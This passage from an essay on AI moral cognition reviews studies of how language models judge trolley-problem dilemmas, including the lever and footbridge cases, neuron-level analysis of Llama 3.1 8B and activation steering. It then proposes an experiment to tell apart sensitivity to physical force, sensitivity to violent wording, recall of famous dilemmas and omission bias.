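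*A moral Turing test* gave GPT-3.5 davinci-002 and davinci-003 the dilemmas from Greene's early experiments and found that both models, like people, endorsed the impersonal sacrifices more readily than the personal ones. The difference therefore goes back at least to 2022, before the current methods of safety training. The models could have learned it from human writing in general, but they could also have been recalling Greene's dilemmas, which had been in print for two decades. The results also don't show how a purely pretrained model would respond, because OpenAI had already trained both models to follow instructions.

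*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company tended to give similar weight to concerns such as care and loyalty. Its author considers this consistent with an effect of post-training, but does not claim more because the sample of questions and replies was small. Companies also choose different training text, which could produce the same pattern.

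### Inside Llama 3.1 8B

All of this evidence comes from what models write. In principle, researchers could also look inside a model for signals that distinguish pushing a person from diverting the trolley. Dasdan and colleagues took a first step with Llama 3.1 8B, using 54 moral prompts that included the standard lever and footbridge cases.

Dasdan and colleagues used Transluce, a platform that lists which of a model's neurons (the small units whose outputs make up a layer's calculation) respond unusually strongly during a conversation. To make neurons comparable, Transluce divides each one's activation by an extreme value that it reaches only about once in 100,000 tokens. It also gives each neuron a short description, written by another AI system, of the kind of text it responds to, and groups neurons with similar descriptions into clusters. Dasdan and colleagues counted a neuron as related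 to ethics if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm" or "duty", and removed false matches by hand.

The largest clusters of neurons covered similar topics for the lever and footbridge prompts. For the lever, these topics were medical and scientific terms (172 neurons), trains (113), mathematics (110), law (89) and the Bible (82). The largest cluster about ethics ranked eighth, with 77 neurons. Clusters related to ethics made up 12.6 percent of the total for the lever and 13.5 percent for the footbridge.

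Yet when Hatemo and colleagues tested the same model with personas, it endorsed diverting the trolley far more often than pushing someone. Its calculations must therefore differ somehow between the two cases, and counting topics is probably too coarse a method to detect the difference.

The 15 stories with different switching mechanisms don't show whether force matters either, because the agent never applies force to the victim in any of them. Some of the leading clusters followed the vocabulary of the prompt. The military order brought a military cluster to the top, and the laser sensor brought up one about optics. Clusters related to ethics had their largest share, 18.3 percent, when the agent deceived the trolley's conductor, compared with 11.4 percent for the plain lever. That might reflect the moral weight of deception, but with one run per story it might also be chance.

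Neurons related to ethics made up about 5 percent of the total for every type of prompt, but they ranked higher in the trolley stories. The first one was typically third in the list for those stories and ninth for the general dilemmas and role-playing prompts.

These figures don't show what caused a verdict. A neuron can respond strongly without affecting the answer, and the data mix responses to the prompt with responses to the model's own reply. Dasdan and colleagues present the study as exploratory and say its design cannot distinguish between overlapping vocabulary, counting, learned caution and real sensitivity to the subject as explanations. The study supports a narrow claim about which topics are active inside one small model, now well behind the leading ones, but not a general claim about why models reject the push.

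To find causes, researchers have to change a model's internal state and see whether its answers change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for broad moral concerns by a method called steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the list of numbers at one layer, *v* is a direction associated with one kind of moral concern, and α sets how far to move *h* along *v*, or in the opposite direction if α is negative. Dasdan and colleagues also tried narrower directions, built from small sets of features that an algorithm had extracted from the model. They report that steering changed the models' outputs. But the directions represented general concerns such as care and fairness, not bodily force or the use of someone as a means.

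### Sensitivity to force without a body

Even if a model judged the push more harshly in completely new stories, it might not be responding to personal force, which is force from the agent's own muscles. People recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, which suggests that part of their aversion to harming others is a trained bodily response to a kind of movement. A language model has no muscles and has never hurt anyone or flinched from doing so. It may instead be responding to words such as "shove" and "hurl", which people use when they condemn violence.

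The human experiments also used written stories. Participants pushed nobody, and researchers inferred their sensitivity to force from their ratings of text. By the same standard, a model is sensitive to force if its verdict depends on whether the agent's muscles move the victim, regardless of how the story is worded. Whether that sensitivity comes from bodily experience or from text is a separate question.

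The two sides make different predictions about stories in which the violence of the wording doesn't match the force the agent uses on the victim. Suppose that in one story the agent rests both palms on the man's back and straightens his arms. No violent word appears, but the force is the same as in a shove. In a second story, the agent wrenches a lever and slams the trolley onto the side track, where it kills someone as before. The language is violent, but the agent uses no force on the victim. A model that responds to wording should judge the second story more harshly, while one that responds to force should judge the first more harshly.

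Another good test is Greene and colleagues' collision story, in which Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man to his death as a foreseen side effect. People judge this very leniently, but a model that had only learned to associate knocking people off bridges with wrongdoing would condemn it.

One result with pictures favours the sceptics, though it is about means and not force. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, LLaMA-3.2-90B was less willing to use someone as a means when the dilemma was presented as text, but not when it was presented as a picture. A model with a firm grasp of the distinction should apply it in both formats, unless it misread the picture. The benchmark's trolley stories are weak evidence about force, since the agent presses a button. They also give the people a race, a sex and often a job, any of which could affect the verdict.

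### An experiment to separate the explanations

The four explanations disagree about enough cases that one large experiment could tell them apart. Researchers would take the four stories that vary force and means independently and retell them in many unfamiliar settings, such as a barge adrift on a canal. They would word each story both plainly and violently, and include the original trolley versions for comparison. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the difference.

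| Change | Recall | Distinction learned from writing | Avoidance of harmful-sounding output | Omission bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar setting, same choice | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains if the push still sounds violent | No gap |
| Plain words for the push, violent words for the diversion | Gap remains in the famous stories | Gap remains | Gap shrinks or reverses | No gap |
| A sandbag on the railing instead of a man | Rejects the push | Accepts the push | May reject it if the wording is violent | Some reluctance |
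| Same model before post-training | Gap present | Gap present | Little or no gap | No gap |
| Someone else is about to divert or push, and the agent can stop them | Allows the diversion, stops the push | Allows the diversion, stops the push | Probably stops the push | Allows both |

No single row is enough to show which explanation is right. For example, recall and a learned distinction both predict a gap before post-training, and only the unfamiliar settings and the sandbag distinguish them. The last row isolates omission bias, but it adds a second person, and OffTheRails showed that this alone can change people's judgments.

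The questions would also need controls. "Yes" should mean acting in half of them and doing nothing in the other half, so that a tendency to say no is not mistaken for a moral view. The order and labels of the options should also vary, since Oh and Demberg found that both can change a model's choices.

The number of settings matters more than the number of runs, because even a thousand answers to one story are evidence only about that story. If a model's gap varied between settings with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, 40 settings would give a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points on the average gap. That is barely precise enough to detect an effect of about 15 points, which is the effect that using someone as a means has on people. With 160 settings, the margin would be about 6 points.

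Comparing models before and after post-training is the hardest part. A pretrained model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Recent training text also contains many conversations with earlier chatbots, some of them about trolleys. A new pretrained model may therefore have learned the cautious answers of older post-trained ones, so a gap between its judgments of the two cases would not prove that it learned the distinction from people. Open models whose training text predates ChatGPT would be a cleaner test.

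Researchers could then check the result by steering the model's internal activations. They would use half of the settings to find two directions, one that separates stories with force from stories without it and one that separates violent wording from plain wording. In the other half, they would subtract each direction in turn while the model judged the push. If removing the wording direction closed the gap and removing the force direction did not, the model would have been responding to how people write about violence.
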